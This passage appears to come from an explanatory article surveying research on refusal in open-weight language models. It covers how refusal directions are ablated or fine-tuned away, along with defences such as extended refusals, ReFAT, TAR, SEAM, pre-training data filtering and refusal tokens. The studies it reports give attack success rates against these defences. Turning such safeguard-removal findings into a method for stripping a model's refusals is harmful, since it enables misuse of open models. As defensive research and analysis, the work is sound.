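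Real models can lose refusal in a similar way. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, harmless fine-tuning outweighed the refusal signal without erasing it. Ponkshe and colleagues found no distinct safety subspace in the models they studied, and those models also became more harmful after fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, which concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" to a model's capabilities and rarely alters them.

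Entanglement between safety and capability would protect an open model only if removing refusal, and every other easy way of getting harmful answers, damaged the model's capability.

### Spreading refusal out

Developers could instead make refusal less concentrated. Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that refusal is easy to isolate because most refusals are short and formulaic. They fine-tuned three models to give extended refusals, which begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline, then explain why. The training data combined 4,289 of these with 5,711 ordinary examples. The table shows the effect of ablating a refusal direction recomputed for each model.

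| Model | Refusals | Harmful requests refused, before → after ablation | MMLU, before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Ordinary | 100% → 20.7% | 47.5 → 46.8 |
| | Extended | 100% → 92.7% | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Ordinary | 93.1% → 15.1% | 65.6 → 64.0 |
| | Extended | 100% → 90.9% | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ordinary | 93.8% → 13.6% | 60.9 → 59.6 |
| | Extended | 100% → 96.7% | 59.6 → 54.4 |

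In two of the models, ablation lowered MMLU scores by about five points after extended-refusal training, compared with about one point before it. The researchers conclude that refusal had become more entangled with general abilities. But the 3B model lost only half a point and still refused 91% of harmful requests, so its robustness does not seem to depend on entanglement.

The experiment ablated one direction at a time, so it can't distinguish a refusal signal spread over many directions from one that lies along a direction the method missed. It also did not test fine-tuning.

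Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers an explanation for why refusal is so concentrated in the first place. Suppose that training teaches a model to begin its answer with the word r. The gradient of the error with respect to the last layer's activation is then

g = −w_r + Σ_k p_k w_k

Here w_k is the vector that the model's final map uses to score word k, and p_k is the probability the model currently gives that word. Training pushes the activation against this gradient and so towards w_r. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for all harmful requests in the same direction, whatever their topic.

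Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It is 1 if everything lies along one direction and higher if the singular values are more even. For a matrix that records only the first word of each refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common word. If 80% of refusals begin with "I", it is 1.25, and if 16 openings are equally common, it is 16.

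Labunets taught a model with one billion weights to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different words that opened the refusals from one to 16. With more opening words, the differences between activations on refused and harmless prompts had a higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction reduced refusal less. This suggests that refusal is easy to remove partly because the training data is repetitive, and that separability does not make easy removal inevitable. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and Labunets thinks varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defence.

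### Training without the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues trained models to refuse even when the refusal direction is missing. Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model on refusals of harmful requests while removing that direction from its activations part of the time, so the model has to learn other ways to recognise these requests. Because the direction changes during training, the method recomputes it every few steps. The training data also includes ordinary conversations to preserve capability.

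The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers when the researchers ablated the refusal direction. The comparison model was trained on the same data but kept its refusal component throughout.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT | MMLU, original → ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 65.9 → 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 58.9 → 58.2 |
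| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 52.0 → 52.4 |

MMLU scores changed by at most 0.7 points, so a model can learn to keep refusing after its main refusal direction is removed, with almost no loss of capability. Safety that is separable from capability is therefore not necessarily easy to remove by ablation.

ReFAT still failed on some disguised requests, particularly those that led the model to answer in another language or in slang. The researchers suggest that the instructions they used to compute the direction were not varied enough.

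Resistance to ablation also did not stop other kinds of tampering. Hossain and colleagues raised the harmfulness score of a ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B above 0.74.

### Training against fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant training extends the same principle to changes in the weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR that repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model. It then adjusts the original weights θ so that the model would be safer after the attack:

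minimise λ₁ L_safety(attack(θ)) + λ₂ L_capability(θ)

The first term measures safety after the simulated attack, the second measures capability before it, and the λs set their relative importance.

The researchers first used TAR to suppress knowledge. Llama 3 8B originally answered 70.5% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR version averaged 35.2%, while versions protected by one of four other methods averaged 61–66%. But TAR also reduced accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

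TAR was much less effective at protecting refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack. Refusal may be harder to protect because the model still has the knowledge to answer, so fine-tuning only has to change whether it answers.

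Later tests were less favourable. Hossain and colleagues tested the version of TAR that its developers released and found that its worst harmfulness score after tampering was 0.12 lower than that of ordinary Llama 3 8B. However, before tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Some of the difference came from answers in the wrong format, but allowing for this raised the score only to 0.24. Because detailed and convincing answers receive higher harmfulness scores, a less capable model may score lower even if it refuses no more often.

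Hossain and colleagues also applied TAR and six other defences to three models. TAR lowered average harmfulness after malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 in one model and had no effect in the other two. Two of the other defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1, yet average harmfulness after tampering was still at least 0.70. So a large loss of capability doesn't guarantee any robustness.

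These defences may be more useful against weaker tampering. When only 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and training was short, a carefully tuned version of one defence, Booster, lowered the harmfulness of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of a Llama base model only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such a defence could help when harmful examples get into a dataset by accident, but it would not stop a determined attacker.

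### Making misuse destroy the model

SEAM, a method introduced by Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, deliberately entangles harmful training with capability. Let g_h be the gradient of the error on harmful answers and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model so that these gradients point in opposite directions, by adding their cosine to the quantity that training minimises. If someone later takes a small step of size η to learn harmful answers, the error on ordinary tasks changes by approximately

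−η g_b·g_h

For example, if g_h = (3, 0) and g_b = (−2, 1), their dot product is −6, so a step of size 0.1 raises the ordinary error by 0.6. SEAM also makes harmful answers less likely from the start, so learning them takes more steps and does more damage.

SEAM's entanglement should also penalise fine-tuning that builds a new way around refusal, which deleting a shared representation would not do. It has little effect until someone tries to misuse the model. In Llama 2 7B, SEAM lowered the average score on four capability tests only from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the model could still learn ordinary tasks about as well as before.

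The researchers then fine-tuned the model on kinds of harm that SEAM's training had not covered. After the strongest attack, the ordinary model scored 77.5% for harmfulness and 48.9% for capability, while the SEAM model scored 0% and 26.6%. The weakest attack left the SEAM model's capability at 49.7% and raised its harmfulness to 11.7%, compared with 27.1% for the ordinary model. The researchers count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its capability exceeds 30%, so the weakest attack narrowly succeeded against the SEAM model.

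The coupling applies only to updates that resemble the harmful training SEAM prepared the model for. Wang and colleagues tried several attacks designed to get around it, but left open whether other attacks could teach harmful tasks while preserving capability. *TamperBench* did not include SEAM, but it did include SDD, another method intended to make a model's answers worse after harmful fine-tuning. In two of the three models tested, adding SDD changed average harmfulness after malicious tampering by at most 0.04.

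Defences against fine-tuning also leave harmful knowledge in the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that attacks that involve no fine-tuning raised their success rates against defended models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Leaving the dangerous capability out

If a model never learns how to do something dangerous, removing its refusals can't make it explain how. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter used keywords and removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A less strict filter also ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and kept those classified as harmless.

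The filtered models still did poorly on questions about the removed material after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text. They were more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after pre-training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Someone who wants the missing capability has to teach it to the model, which is much harder than stopping the model from refusing.

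A filtered model could still use dangerous information in its prompt, for example from a search tool. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers can't rely on refusal or monitoring to prevent this in an open model, because users can disable both. Filtering is also less suited to preventing harmful behaviour that needs no specialist knowledge, such as writing abusive messages.

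Filtering works best if the dangerous knowledge is separable, meaning that ordinary abilities do not depend on it and cannot easily substitute for it. Knowledge of hacking may be harder to separate than knowledge of biological threats, because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot left cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so leaving out the material prevented only about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point increase.

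The comparison with biological threats is not a fair test of whether hacking is harder to separate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new model uses the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in later training. The new model may already have learned about hacking in pre-training, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start.

### The uses of separability

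Separability also has benefits. The most direct is a lower alignment tax, as with NSPO, but it also makes a model's capabilities easier to measure. If evaluators can switch refusal off without changing anything else, they can test how well the model performs tasks it would normally refuse. Developers need this information before releasing weights, because others may remove the refusals later. If switching refusal off also damages capability, the evaluation will underestimate the danger.

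Repairs can be more targeted too. Abu Shairah and colleagues cite work by Bhardwaj and colleagues (2024), who restored safety after harmless fine-tuning by adding a "safety vector" to the model's weights. This is only useful if adding the vector does not undo what the model learned from fine-tuning, so it depends on safety and capability being at least partly separable.

Developers can also build in a separate control for refusal. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trains a model to begin each response with a marker that indicates whether it is about to refuse or answer, with different refusal markers for five categories of request. The marker strongly influences the rest of the response but does not guarantee it. A developer can therefore adjust how readily the model refuses one category of request without retraining the model. The provider of a hosted model can keep this control to itself, but anyone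 can change the setting in an open model.
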